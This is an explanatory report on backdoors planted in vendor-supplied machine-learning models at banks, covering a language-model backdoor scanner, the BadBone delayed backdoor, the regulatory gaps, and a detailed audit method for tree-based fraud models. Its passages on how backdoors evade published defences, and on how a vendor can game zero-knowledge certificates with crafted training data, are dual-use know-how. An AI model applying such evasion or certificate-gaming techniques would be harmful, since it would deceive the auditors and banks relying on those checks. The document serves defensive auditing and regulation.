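In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that also exploits memorisation. According to The Hacker News, it first gets the model to reproduce memorised text, which may include poisoned training examples. It then picks out suspicious fragments and scores each one on three signs of a backdoor. First, when the prompt contains a real trigger, the model concentrates on the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text, and its output becomes much less random. Second, backdoored models tend to leak their poisoned training data. Third, they often respond to an incomplete or slightly altered trigger. Finally, the scanner ranks the most likely triggers. It needs no further training or prior knowledge of the backdoor.

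Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files, so a bank cannot use it on a service that runs on a vendor's servers. Microsoft also says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and does not expect it to find every kind of backdoor. A backdoor like the fictional advertisements would probably be harder to detect. The scanner does not work on an ordinary fraud model, which returns a number and has no memorised text to reproduce, but it could help with security tools built on language models that anyone can download.

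### BadBone, a backdoor that waits for the buyer

TrojAI's detectors examine a model as the buyer receives it. *BadBone* (2026) describes a backdoor that is still inactive at that point. The attacker plants it in a backbone, a large pre-trained image network that other developers adapt to their own tasks. The backdoor becomes active only after a developer adapts the network by prompt learning, which means learning a pattern to add to every input while leaving the network's weights unchanged. Even then, it affects only images that contain the trigger.

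In one test reported in Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time before adaptation, the same rate as on a clean network. After adaptation, it worked close to 99% of the time on standard image tests. The attacker needed only images similar to the developer's data, not the data itself.

The researchers tried six published defences, and most of the backdoored models passed. Neural Cleanse and ABS, another trigger-inversion tool, classified all six models they were run on as clean. MNTD, which had also performed poorly on the backdoors that protect one malware family, usually detected the larger models of one design but missed most of the others. A repair method called CLP suppressed the backdoor but left the models too inaccurate to use, while another, D-BR, left the backdoor in place.

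The attack works only under demanding conditions. The developer has to download the attacker's network, adapt it by prompt learning, and follow the attacker's advice on how to match the network's original classes to the new ones. The attacker also has to guess roughly what the network will be used for. When the researchers prepared the backdoor with images very different from those in the developer's task, the trigger still worked in one case, but the adapted model was nearly useless at its intended task, and a developer would have noticed. Help Net Security reports that nobody has seen the attack outside the laboratory.

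Prompt learning of this kind does not apply to gradient-boosted trees, so the immediate risk is to vendors that build on downloaded neural networks. A vendor that scanned its base model after downloading it could truthfully report a clean result and still sell a backdoored product. It would need to scan the adapted model again with the learned pattern in place, and even then the scan might miss the trigger.

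## What financial regulators and security agencies ask of buyers

Bank supervisors in the US, the UK and the EU expect a bank to check a model it buys, monitor the model's results and manage the supplier. None of their main texts specifically requires a test for planted behaviour. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires measures against data and model poisoning, but those duties do not cover systems for detecting financial fraud. Security agencies write more directly about tampered models, but only as advice.

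| Text | Is it binding on a bank that buys a fraud model? | Closest it comes to a backdoor test |
|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | No, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices | Understanding the vendor's design and data, and monitoring results |
| UK model risk principles, in force since May 2024 | They are supervisory expectations, for banks with approved capital models | Validation to the bank's own standard |
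| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025 | Yes | Rights to inspect the vendor, and general security testing |
| EU AI Act, Article 15, from December 2027 | No, because the duty falls on providers of high-risk systems | Measures to detect poisoning, "where appropriate" |
| Security agencies' guidance | No | Checking where a model came from, scanning it and testing it |

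### The 2011 US guidance

For 15 years, American banks followed guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued jointly in 2011. In this guidance, which bankers usually call SR 11-7, the OCC (2011) told banks to hold vendors' models to the same principles as their own, although the process could differ somewhat. Banks were to require vendors to provide evidence of how they had developed the model, test results and a statement of its limitations. Banks were also to find out what data the vendor had used, monitor the model against the bank's own outcomes and review it at least once a year.

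The OCC added that a model's developer could not be the only source of information for judging its quality. In practice, many buyers have little other information, and most firms in the UK survey relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms.

If the vendor kept its code closed, the OCC expected the bank to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs slightly and checking that the score changes by a reasonable amount. The OCC also suggested changing several inputs at once to look for unexpected interactions, and a backdoor trigger is roughly that kind of interaction. But the guidance was meant to find unstable models, not sabotage, and did not specify how many fields to vary together. With 30 fields and ten plausible values for each, there are 43,500 ways to set two fields and about four million ways to set three. A bank that tried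 every pair could still have missed the three-field triggers that worked on loan data.

Benchmarking means running a second model on the same items. If a bank's own simple model gave the stolen-card camera order a score of 0.12 and the vendor's model gave it 0.002, the bank could investigate the difference. This could expose a backdoor that thieves were already using, unless the second model had the same one. However, models without backdoors also often disagree, and the OCC warned that a discrepancy does not necessarily mean that either model is wrong.

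The 2011 text did contain one control against tampering. It called for banks to let only approved people change a model's code and to log every change so that auditors could check it. This helps against a thief who edits the model on the bank's servers, but not against a vendor's employee who had permission to make the change.

### What replaced it in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued a shorter text, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that SR 26-2 replaces SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws its examiner handbook on model risk management, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models.

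The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data or methodology as proprietary, but says the principles of model risk management still apply. Sound practice is to understand the model's design, development data and performance, have the bank's staff or an outside party validate it, and keep checking its results. The guidance doesn't explain how a bank should understand development data that the vendor won't share.

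Several of the more specific instructions are gone, including those for a yearly review, a log of code changes and a contingency plan for losing a vendor, along with the advice to use sensitivity analysis on closed models. Banks also no longer have to require developmental evidence from the vendor. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the expectations for vendor models as "streamlined".

The guidance is also explicitly unenforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but under a footnote the agencies can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. If a bank lost heavily through a fraud model it had never examined, supervisors would have to show that its conduct was unsafe, not just that it had skipped a step in the guidance.

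### Which models the US guidance covers

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a gradient-boosted fraud model. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, lists fraud detection models among those that large banks govern this way. The guidance doesn't cover a language model that sorts security alerts, but the agencies still expect the bank to choose suitable controls for it.

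The definition of a model also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A validator who read the definition narrowly might examine the decision trees in a vendor's product and skip the rules around them. In Cylance's antivirus software, a list of exceptions overrode the model's score, and an insider could hide a backdoor in a list like that.

Security products may get even less attention. In *Banking Organizations and Validation of Vendor and Other Third-Party Products*, the email-security company Proofpoint told its bank customers that the 2011 guidance did not require validation of its products because it did not build financial models. Proofpoint's reading is open to question under the 2026 text, because a malware score is a quantitative estimate that a statistical method produces from data, which fits the new definition of a model. But the agencies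 define model risk by its adverse financial consequences, so a bank could plausibly treat a malware detector as a security tool and leave it to another department.

That department would still have to manage the supplier. Separate US guidance on third parties covers the whole relationship. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group, summarises its stages as planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. A bank can follow these steps and learn a lot about a vendor's finances and security but nothing about the vendor's model.

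### What examiners have been asking

Supervisors can also question banks during examinations without issuing new rules. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters story from June 2026, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas. Examiners also asked about vendors, subcontractors and "kill switches" for stopping a system. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October examiners were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control AI agents.

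Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither mentions a question about backdoors. Asking where a model comes from is at least relevant, because a bank that doesn't know would struggle to investigate a suspicious score.

Many smaller banks also answer to state supervisors. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reports that the state agencies' umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. These agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them far below the $30 billion line.

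Two requests for input may lead to further changes in federal policy, though neither creates a duty. The OCC announced in April that the agencies would ask for information on banks' use of AI. The FDIC has also asked for views on its technology examinations. Its request cites banks' growing reliance on outside technology suppliers, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

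### The UK's model risk principles

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its principles in a 2023 supervisory statement, SS1/23. They apply to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. A bank should satisfy itself that vendor models have been validated to the same standard it sets for its own. It should also check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, validate its own use of the product, and monitor the results.

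Comparing a vendor's model with the bank's own standard doesn't help against backdoors if the bank doesn't look for them in its own models. Few banks would think to look, since they know who built those models. The principles therefore give a bank good reason to ask for the vendor's validation report, but not to expect the report to include a search for triggers.

They deal better with the rules around a model. A bank should consider applying the relevant parts of its model risk framework to complex decision rules that have a material effect on its business, even if those rules do not count as a model. A list of exceptions that could override fraud scores would be a good candidate.

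The statement sets out what supervisors expect and does not itself create legal rules. Firms in the UK survey reported difficulties with vendors' models, which suggests that the expectation is hard to meet.

### Audit rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets binding rules for how banks, insurers and most other financial firms manage technology risks, including those from suppliers. If a supplier's service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier must cooperate, and the auditors must have the right skills if the service is technically complex.

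These rights could matter a lot when a scoring service runs on the vendor's servers. An auditor who can inspect the vendor's software might find the extra code behind a signature-based backdoor, which is impossible to detect from the scores alone. The detectors from the TrojAI programme also require access to the model itself, which a bank using such a service would not otherwise have.

DORA does not tell auditors to look for backdoors in models. Its list of suitable tests includes vulnerability scans, penetration tests and, where feasible, source code reviews. A bank could run all of these tests on a fraud model with a backdoor in its decision trees and find nothing, because the code that runs the trees would be sound.

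The law has other limits. A bank has to decide whether fraud scoring is a critical or important function, and a small product might not qualify. The law covers ongoing technology services from a supplier, so it is less clear whether it covers a one-off purchase of a model file. If an inspection would affect the rights of the vendor's other customers, the bank and the vendor can agree on another form of assurance. A vendor that had trained one model on many banks' payments would have a plausible reason to ask for this, and the bank might get a certificate instead of an inspection.

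### Why the AI Act leaves out fraud detection

The AI Act imposes most of its technical requirements on "high-risk" systems, which it identifies mainly by their purpose. The high-risk category for assessing people's creditworthiness excludes "AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud", according to the wording quoted by Leaseurope, a leasing trade association.

The exception matters most for systems that check loan applications. A model that scores card payments does not assess creditworthiness, so it would be outside this category even without the exception.

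In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission reads the exception for detecting financial fraud as covering only systems whose main intended use is fraud detection. A tool that looks for forged payslips qualifies, even if its output later feeds into the credit decision. Anti-money-laundering systems do not count as detecting financial fraud, but they are also outside the high-risk category unless they are linked to a credit assessment and meant to serve that purpose too.

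For insurers, the category covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not cover motor insurance or systems for managing health-insurance claims. It has no exception for fraud detection, so a pricing system that can also detect fraud remains high-risk unless the fraud feature is a separate system. Of the two models that Kühlem and colleagues attacked, the health-claims model would be high-risk if an insurer used it to set premiums, but the vehicle-fraud model would not be.

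Classification depends on the purpose that the provider, usually the vendor, declares. This could cause disputes over a product that gives one score for both fraud and default risk. To stop vendors from splitting a product to avoid the rules, the Commission says it will assess linked systems as a whole if together they materially influence a decision about a person. It is unclear how this fits with letting a fraud system's output feed into a credit decision.

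The draft guidelines may still change. The Commission opened its consultation on 19 May 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, predicts a final version by the end of the year. It notes that the guidelines are not law, but that authorities will start from them.

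Antivirus and intrusion-detection models are mostly outside the Act's high-risk category too. The category includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity.

### What the duty to resist poisoning would add

The security duty in Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces in full, does not apply to fraud models. It requires providers of high-risk systems to make them resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to attacks on pre-trained components (model poisoning).

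The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that explicitly mentions the problem, and a provider could reasonably conclude that it had to search for backdoors. But Article 15 prescribes no test or pass mark, and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, draws on machine-learning research to examine the difficulties of applying such provisions, partly to help the people writing the standards.

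A more basic difficulty is that the vendor may be dishonest. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, the bank's loan classifier would be high-risk, so Snoogle would have to protect it against poisoning. But Snoogle planted the backdoor itself and is not an unauthorised third party. Other laws would presumably forbid the deception, but this article relies on the provider to do the checking, so it is better suited to an honest provider whose training data an outsider has poisoned. It is less clear how the article applies to an employee who acts without the company's knowledge.

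Nobody has to comply with this duty yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. According to the National Law Review, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the deadline for credit assessment and the other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Article 15*, in an online edition of the Act, gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

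### Advice from security agencies

In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, led the development of non-binding international guidance on supply chains for AI and machine learning. It covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services, and treats poisoned data and tampered models as risks for any organisation that buys AI. It recommends assessing suppliers, finding out where models and data came from, verifying files, and testing and monitoring the system.

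*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published in April 2024, advises buyers to inspect imported models in an isolated environment before using them, with AI-specific scanners if available. It recommends the scanners for finding malicious code, not backdoors in a model's trees or weights.

In its voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, published in January 2025, the UK government asks developers to test models before release. It asks the organisations running them to analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, including the effects of data poisoning. This log analysis would be useful to a bank once thieves had started using a backdoor's trigger. The G7's Cyber Expert Group, which brings together financial authorities, mentioned poisoning in a September 2025 statement on AI, but said it was not setting guidance or regulatory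 expectations.

The most detailed material for US financial firms is a framework the Treasury released in February 2026. JD Supra's *U.S. Treasury Releases AI Risk Management Tools for Financial Institutions* describes about 230 control objectives, including some on data provenance and vendors' AI. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a law firm's commentary, adds that the framework explicitly covers vendor transparency, document exchange, audit rights and which events count as incidents. No law requires banks to adopt the framework, but Lowenstein Sandler expects examiners to base their questions on it, as they have with earlier technology standards.

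### The dispute over vendors' secrecy

All of these checks are easier if the vendor discloses its model's features, training data and finished trees. Vendors have reason not to, because these are what they sell, and a customer who had them could copy the product or pass it to a rival.

Vendors can also argue that secrecy keeps fraudsters from learning the rules, and the experiments give this some support. Skylight Cyber bypassed Cylance's antivirus by reading its list of exceptions, and the malware triggers that Severi and colleagues designed depended on knowing which features the model used. Giving the full model to 200 banks would also create 200 more places where a thief could steal it.

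But secrecy does not protect against the vendor's own staff, who already know the model. It makes evasion harder for outsiders, but it also makes it harder for the buyer to find a planted backdoor. A bank can have a model inspected without the vendor making it public. An outside specialist could examine it on the vendor's premises, under a confidentiality agreement, and give the bank only the findings. The 2026 US guidance accepts validation by outside parties, and EU rules under DORA allow several financial firms to share one audit, which would reduce the number of people who see the model.

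Supervisors generally accept that parts of a model may be proprietary, but they do not excuse the bank from its obligations on those grounds. The Central Bank of Bahrain has the firmest rule, dating from 2008. Under it, a vendor's claim of proprietary technology does not exempt a model from documentation or any other requirement, and both the vendor and the bank must satisfy the central bank. The rule applies to banks' internal rating systems, not to fraud scores.

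The US guidance has no equivalent. It leaves the bank responsible for a model it may not be able to examine, and does not require the vendor to provide anything. An American bank therefore has to negotiate access before signing the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

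## An audit of a vendor's fraud model, step by step

How much a bank can learn from an audit depends mostly on the access it negotiated. Suppose it is buying a fraud-scoring model made of 500 gradient-boosted trees, with 30 input fields and up to 32 leaves per tree. The bank handles a million payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and stops or reviews any payment that scores above 0.08. With the scores alone, an auditor can find a simple trigger. With the trees, the auditor can also prove that certain triggers don't exist. With the training data and code as well, the auditor can check how the trees were made, but still can't rule out every backdoor.

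The auditor also needs a specific claim to test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing the available evidence against a stated claim about a stated part of the system. For example, an auditor can try to disprove the claim that no change to three or fewer fields gets most known frauds below 0.08, but the claim that the model has no backdoor is too broad.

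### Three levels of access

The terms black-box and white-box access come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor can have either outside-the-box access or access to the model without the other. The bank's third level in the table combines the two.

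| What the auditor has | What a good result can rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Poor recall on the known frauds, and one- or two-field triggers among the values tried | Longer triggers, values nobody tried, or software that treats test payments differently |
| Scores and the model file | Any trigger in a chosen group of fields, if an exact search finishes | A backdoor in the software around the trees, or one that looks like a legitimate pattern |
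| Scores, model file, training data and code | Changes to the trees between training and delivery | Poisoned training rows that look ordinary |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are unreliable for finding backdoors, because there are far too many possible inputs to try and the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Without further assumptions, an auditor cannot guarantee how a model will behave from any finite number of queries. An auditor with only black-box access also cannot test a filter or a list of exceptions separately from the model, and a vendor that knows the test can tailor the answers to it.

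Many of the white-box advantages in their paper depend on measuring the effect of tiny input changes, which doesn't work with trees. But an auditor with the model file can calculate other properties of trees exactly, which is harder with a large neural network.

Later papers mostly accept this ranking, with some qualifications. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because only queries show how the actual system behaves. This applies to the bank too, since the file the auditor examines may not be the one running on the vendor's servers. *Access Denied* (2025) attributes many disputes about audit methods to poor access. For example, if an auditor who sees only scores reports a suspicious result, the vendor can reply that the test payments were unrealistic. If the auditor has the model file, both sides can see which trees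 produced the score.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that competition is making AI companies more secretive, which makes black-box methods more attractive. But this does not make those methods better at finding triggers.

The term "grey-box" has more than one meaning. Casper and colleagues use it for partial access to a model's internals. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a company that deploys someone else's model and has its own logs and settings, but not the weights or training data. A contract that promises a "grey-box audit" should therefore list the files the auditor will get. The audit report should also state the auditor's access and methods, as Casper and colleagues recommend, because "independently audited" could mean anything from a few thousand queries to a full rebuild.

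### Recording provenance and checking the structure

Before testing anything, the auditor records which release the bank received, who trained it, where each dataset came from, and a hash of every file, including the feature code, the threshold and any list of exceptions.

The auditor then checks that the model file contains only trees and that the trees use only the 30 declared fields. Any undeclared field, or any code that changes a score after the trees produce it, would need an explanation.

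If the vendor runs the live service, the auditor can send it 10,000 payments and score the same payments with the bank's copy of the file. The scores should match, apart from rounding. A mismatch would show that the service uses another version or does something more than add up the trees' outputs. Matching scores are weaker evidence that the service and the file behave the same way, because 10,000 ordinary payments would almost certainly not include a rare trigger.

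### Reading the trees

A tree with 32 end points has 31 questions, so the model's 500 trees have up to 15,500 questions and 16,000 end points. That is too many to judge by eye, but a short program can pick out odd ones, including end points that subtract an unusually large amount, end points that none of the bank's past payments reach, and questions that isolate a very narrow range, such as amounts between £63.99 and £64.01.

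This would probably expose a careless edit, such as one branch that subtracts 4 from the total. A more careful attacker could subtract 0.04 in each of 100 trees. No single number would look strange, so the auditor has to consider the trees together.

A simple calculation can rule out some triggers. Changing a field affects only the trees that test it, and each of those trees can change the total by no more than the gap between its lowest and highest end points. Suppose the merchant type appears in eight trees, each with a gap of at most 0.2. Changing the merchant type can lower the total by at most 8 × 0.2 = 1.6.

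A fraud with a score of 0.9 has a total of about 2.2. To score below 0.08, its total must drop by about 4.6, to below −2.4. No trigger that uses only the merchant type can lower it that much, whatever the other 29 fields contain. But the stolen-card camera order has a score of 0.12 and a total of −2.0, so it needs a drop of only about 0.4, and the calculation can't rule out such a trigger there. The calculation also gives too loose a limit to be much use for fields that appear in hundreds of trees.

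### Searching for a trigger on known frauds

The next step is to take frauds that the model catches, overwrite a few fields, and see whether the scores fall. Suppose the auditor picks 20 values to try in each of the 30 fields. There are 4,060 ways to choose three fields and 20³ = 8,000 ways to fill them, which makes

4,060 × 8,000 = 32,480,000 combinations.

Trying each one on 100 frauds takes about 3.2 billion scores. A computer that calculates 100,000 scores a second needs about nine hours. The table compares this with a vendor's service that accepts 100 queries a second.

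| Fields in the trigger | Combinations | Time with the file, at 100,000 scores a second | Time with scores only, at 100 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | Under a second | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 174,000 | 3 minutes | 2 days |
| 3 | 32 million | 9 hours | 1 year |
| 4 | 4.4 billion | 51 days | 139 years |
| 5 | 456 billion | 14.5 years | 14,500 years |

The auditor can shorten the longer searches by testing only the fields a thief can set or influence, since a thief can't use the others. If there are 12 of these, the five-field search takes 29 days instead of 14.5 years. Trying each combination on five frauds first, and continuing only if all five get past the model, cuts this to about a day and a half. But this shortcut would nearly always miss a trigger that works on one fraud in three, because all five would get past the model only 0.4% of the time.

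The frauds should also cover different types, because an attacker may want to protect only one. Yang and colleagues designed a backdoor that worked best for a single malware family, and a search that used only other families might have missed it.

Many combinations will lower the scores for legitimate reasons, such as a small payment from a device the customer has used for years. The auditor should look for a combination that lowers the score by much more than the sum of its separate effects. If three changes lower the total by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 separately but by 4.0 together, something in the trees responds specifically to the combination. Among 32 million combinations, a few will appear to work on 100 frauds by chance, so the auditor should test the best candidates on new frauds and on an unrelated model.

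The 20 values are a bigger weakness. Trees compare each field with fixed cut-offs, so changing a value doesn't affect the output if it stays between the same two neighbouring cut-offs. A field with 19 cut-offs therefore has 20 ranges, and testing one value from each covers the field. But 15,500 questions spread over 30 fields is about 517 per field. If all the cut-offs were different, a complete three-field search would take about 18 years. The nine-hour search would miss a trigger that needed an amount within a few pence of £64 unless one of the auditor's 20 amounts fell in that range.

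### What a solver can prove about trees

Exact methods avoid trying every combination one at a time. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) turned a tree model into equations and inequalities for a solver, a program that finds the best solution within given constraints. Their method finds the smallest change to one record that flips the model's decision.

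Each question in the trees becomes a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each end point gets a variable too, and exactly one per tree must be 1. Further constraints keep the answers consistent, so that a payment under £100 is also under £200, and make each active end point agree with the answers leading to it. A final constraint requires the total to fall on the other side of the threshold. The solver then minimises

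α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + α₃₀c₃₀,

where c is 1 for a field that changes and 0 for one that doesn't, and α is the cost of changing that field. An auditor can give a very high cost to fields that a thief cannot edit. Extra constraints can exclude impossible records, such as a payment with two merchant types.

The solver discards large groups of possibilities at once when they cannot contain a better answer. If it finishes, the answer is exact. Kantchelian and colleagues got exact answers for an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s. But they proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The solver had not finished after a day on another 1,000-tree model, which they had trained to resist small changes. A vendor that makes its model harder to evade may therefore also make it harder to audit.

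Their results also show why a short list of changes doesn't prove there is a backdoor. Tree models were the easiest to fool of the types they tested, even though nobody had planted a backdoor in them. For most frauds, the solver will probably find some small change that fools even a clean model. The auditor has reason to suspect a backdoor only if the same change works on many different frauds.

Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, start from a group of fields instead of one record. They check whether changing only those fields can move a model's output by more than a chosen amount. They are mainly interested in fairness, for example whether changing only a person's sex changes a decision, but the same check also applies to triggers. If the answer is no for a group of five fields, then no trigger that uses any or all of those fields can move a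 payment's score by more than that amount. This proof would cover every possible payment, not just 100 known frauds.

The answer will usually be yes for influential fields, and a single example doesn't tell the auditor much. Naik and colleagues therefore estimate how many regions of the input space are affected, with a guaranteed limit on the error. Thirty fields with 20 ranges each give 20³⁰ regions, or about 10³⁹. Their tests used models with 10 to 100 trees, so the bank's 500 trees might be too many. A count of regions also doesn't show how many real payments fall in the affected regions.

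In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) search for glitches, which are places where a model's output jumps and then jumps back as one field rises slightly and the others stay the same. In a breast-cancer model, the predicted likelihood of cancer fell from 0.80 to 0.29 and then went back up to 0.71 as a measurement of cell shape rose from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then 0.0539. Three cancer specialists independently confirmed that this made no medical sense.

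A trigger that includes a narrow range of amounts would create a glitch. With the other trigger fields in place, a fraudulent payment might score 0.30 at £60, 0.01 at £64 and 0.30 again at £68. Chandra and colleagues' method can search for glitches across a whole model or only near given records. In their tests, searching near a record took less than a second. Searching a whole model is NP-complete even when its trees are only four questions deep, but most of their searches finished within about an hour and a half, including some on models with 1,000 trees.

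Glitches are common even in models that nobody is known to have tampered with. A bankruptcy predictor with 200 trees had at least one in each of its 16 fields, and the solver took an average of 39 seconds per field to find them. Some triggers would not cause a glitch. For example, a trigger could use merchant type, which has no natural order, or an amount above the normal range, in which case it might keep working at any higher amount. The auditor can therefore use glitches to decide where to look, but finding none would not clear the vendor.

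All these methods analyze only the trees in the bank's system, so a solver may report a combination of features that no real payment could produce. It will also miss a line in the feature code that replaces a suspicious value before it reaches the trees.

### Retraining, and repeating the audit after updates

With the training data, code, settings and random seeds, the auditor can rebuild the model. If the software gives the same result every time, the rebuilt trees should match the delivered ones exactly. Comparing them would expose any edits an employee made to the trees after training but before the vendor signed them. The comparison also makes it harder for the vendor to hide poisoned data, because trees built from a cleaned-up copy of the data would probably not match.

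A match does not show that the data is sound, since poisoned rows produce the same backdoor in both versions. To check the data, the auditor can train another model on the bank's own payments and compare its scores with the vendor model's on known frauds, with and without the suspicious combinations from the trigger search. The auditor can also look up those combinations in the vendor's data. If 400 rows contain one of them, all labelled genuine and all from the same source in the same week, the vendor should explain why. If the rows come from many customers over several years, the pattern is more likely to be legitimate.

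Each new release needs most of these checks again, because a proof about the old trees doesn't cover retrained ones. Black-box access alone is a poor choice for auditing fraud scores, even after a minor update, because an attacker would prefer the update with the weakest checks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that such access may be enough for minor updates, which may be reasonable for the general-purpose AI models it discusses. The three-field search fits into one night, so the bank can repeat it for every release, but a 51-day search is practical only once or twice a year.

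### Certificates for a model the auditor cannot see

Some vendors will refuse to show anyone the model's trees. One possible compromise is for the vendor to prove cryptographically that the hidden model passed a test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) explains how this works and how a dishonest vendor can cheat.

The vendor first publishes a commitment, which is a number calculated from the model. Nobody can work out the model from this number, and the vendor cannot later claim that it came from a different model. The vendor then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement might be that the committed model is at least 95% accurate on a given set of 1,000 records.

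A vendor that sees the test records before making the commitment can produce a valid proof for a useless model. Luck and colleagues put the test records into the training data with their correct labels, then surrounded each one with slightly altered copies that had the label they wanted the model to give everywhere else. Each record needs two copies per numerical field, one with a slightly higher value and one with a slightly lower value, so 1,000 test records with 30 fields need 60,000 copies. A decision tree trained on this data gives the correct label in a tiny area around each test record and the vendor's preferred label everywhere else.

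A fraud-model vendor could use this attack to pass a recall test with a model that approves nearly everything. In one experiment by Luck and colleagues, the model was over 99% accurate on the audit records but less than 30% accurate on new records of the same kind. They tested the attack on six public datasets, including two about credit. A version for XGBoost needed extra copies of the test records, but it also passed the audits on all three datasets they tried, one of them on credit-card defaults.

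A second proof, showing that the vendor trained the model correctly, would not help, because the vendor did train it correctly, but on dishonest data. Comparing the training data with the test data did not expose the attack either, because the researchers added enough additional copies of the test records that standard statistical tests found no difference between the two datasets' averages and spreads. Six of the nine earlier certificate schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable, some because their designers allowed tests on public datasets.

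The proposed remedy is to reverse the order, so that the vendor commits to the model first and the auditor then draws fresh test records. A bank can do this without advanced cryptography by getting the hash of the finished model before choosing the test payments. It can also choose new test payments for each release, which is especially important with a scoring service because the vendor sees every payment the bank sends, including the tests.

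The new order gives a real guarantee about average performance. With n fresh records, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by δ or more is at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, this is about 0.0007. Suppose the vendor claims that the model misses at most 20% of frauds, and the auditor accepts a measured rate of up to 22% on 10,000 fresh frauds. A model whose true miss rate is above 24% would almost certainly fail. The test records have to be frauds because a model that approves everything would easily be certified as accurate on ordinary payments.

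Even this improved certificate does not rule out a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a backdoor affects only a sparse set of inputs. If thieves had not yet used the trigger, 10,000 fresh frauds would almost certainly include none of those inputs.

A commitment also lets the vendor prove that a particular score came from the committed model. Requiring such proofs would expose extra software on the vendor's servers that changes scores. Proving every score might take too much computing, so the bank could demand proofs only for frauds that customers report and that had received low scores. If a hidden signature check had lowered one of those scores, the vendor could not prove that the committed trees produced it. But if the backdoor was in the trees themselves, the proof would be valid and would falsely reassure the bank.

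### How the audit compares with code review

Casper and colleagues compare black-box testing to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. The comparison works well for the early steps of the audit. Whether reviewing software or a model, the reviewer needs the version that customers run, a record of who changed it, and a way to confirm that the finished product came from the approved materials. A programmer can review the feature code, the exceptions and the software that applies the threshold like any other code.

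The comparison is weaker for the trees. Their questions are much easier to read than the weights of a neural network, but reading them doesn't show what they are for. A line of ordinary code that approves every payment of £64.00 from one town has no honest explanation, while the same branch in a tree could come from a coincidence in the training data. No specification defines what each branch should do, and the score depends on the sum of 500 trees, so a harmful pattern may not be visible in any one of them.

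The training data is in some ways the source code for the model's trees, but reviewing it row by row, as a programmer reviews code line by line, may not reveal a backdoor. Every row in a poisoned dataset may describe a genuine payment with the correct label, because an attacker can poison the data just by choosing which rows to include.

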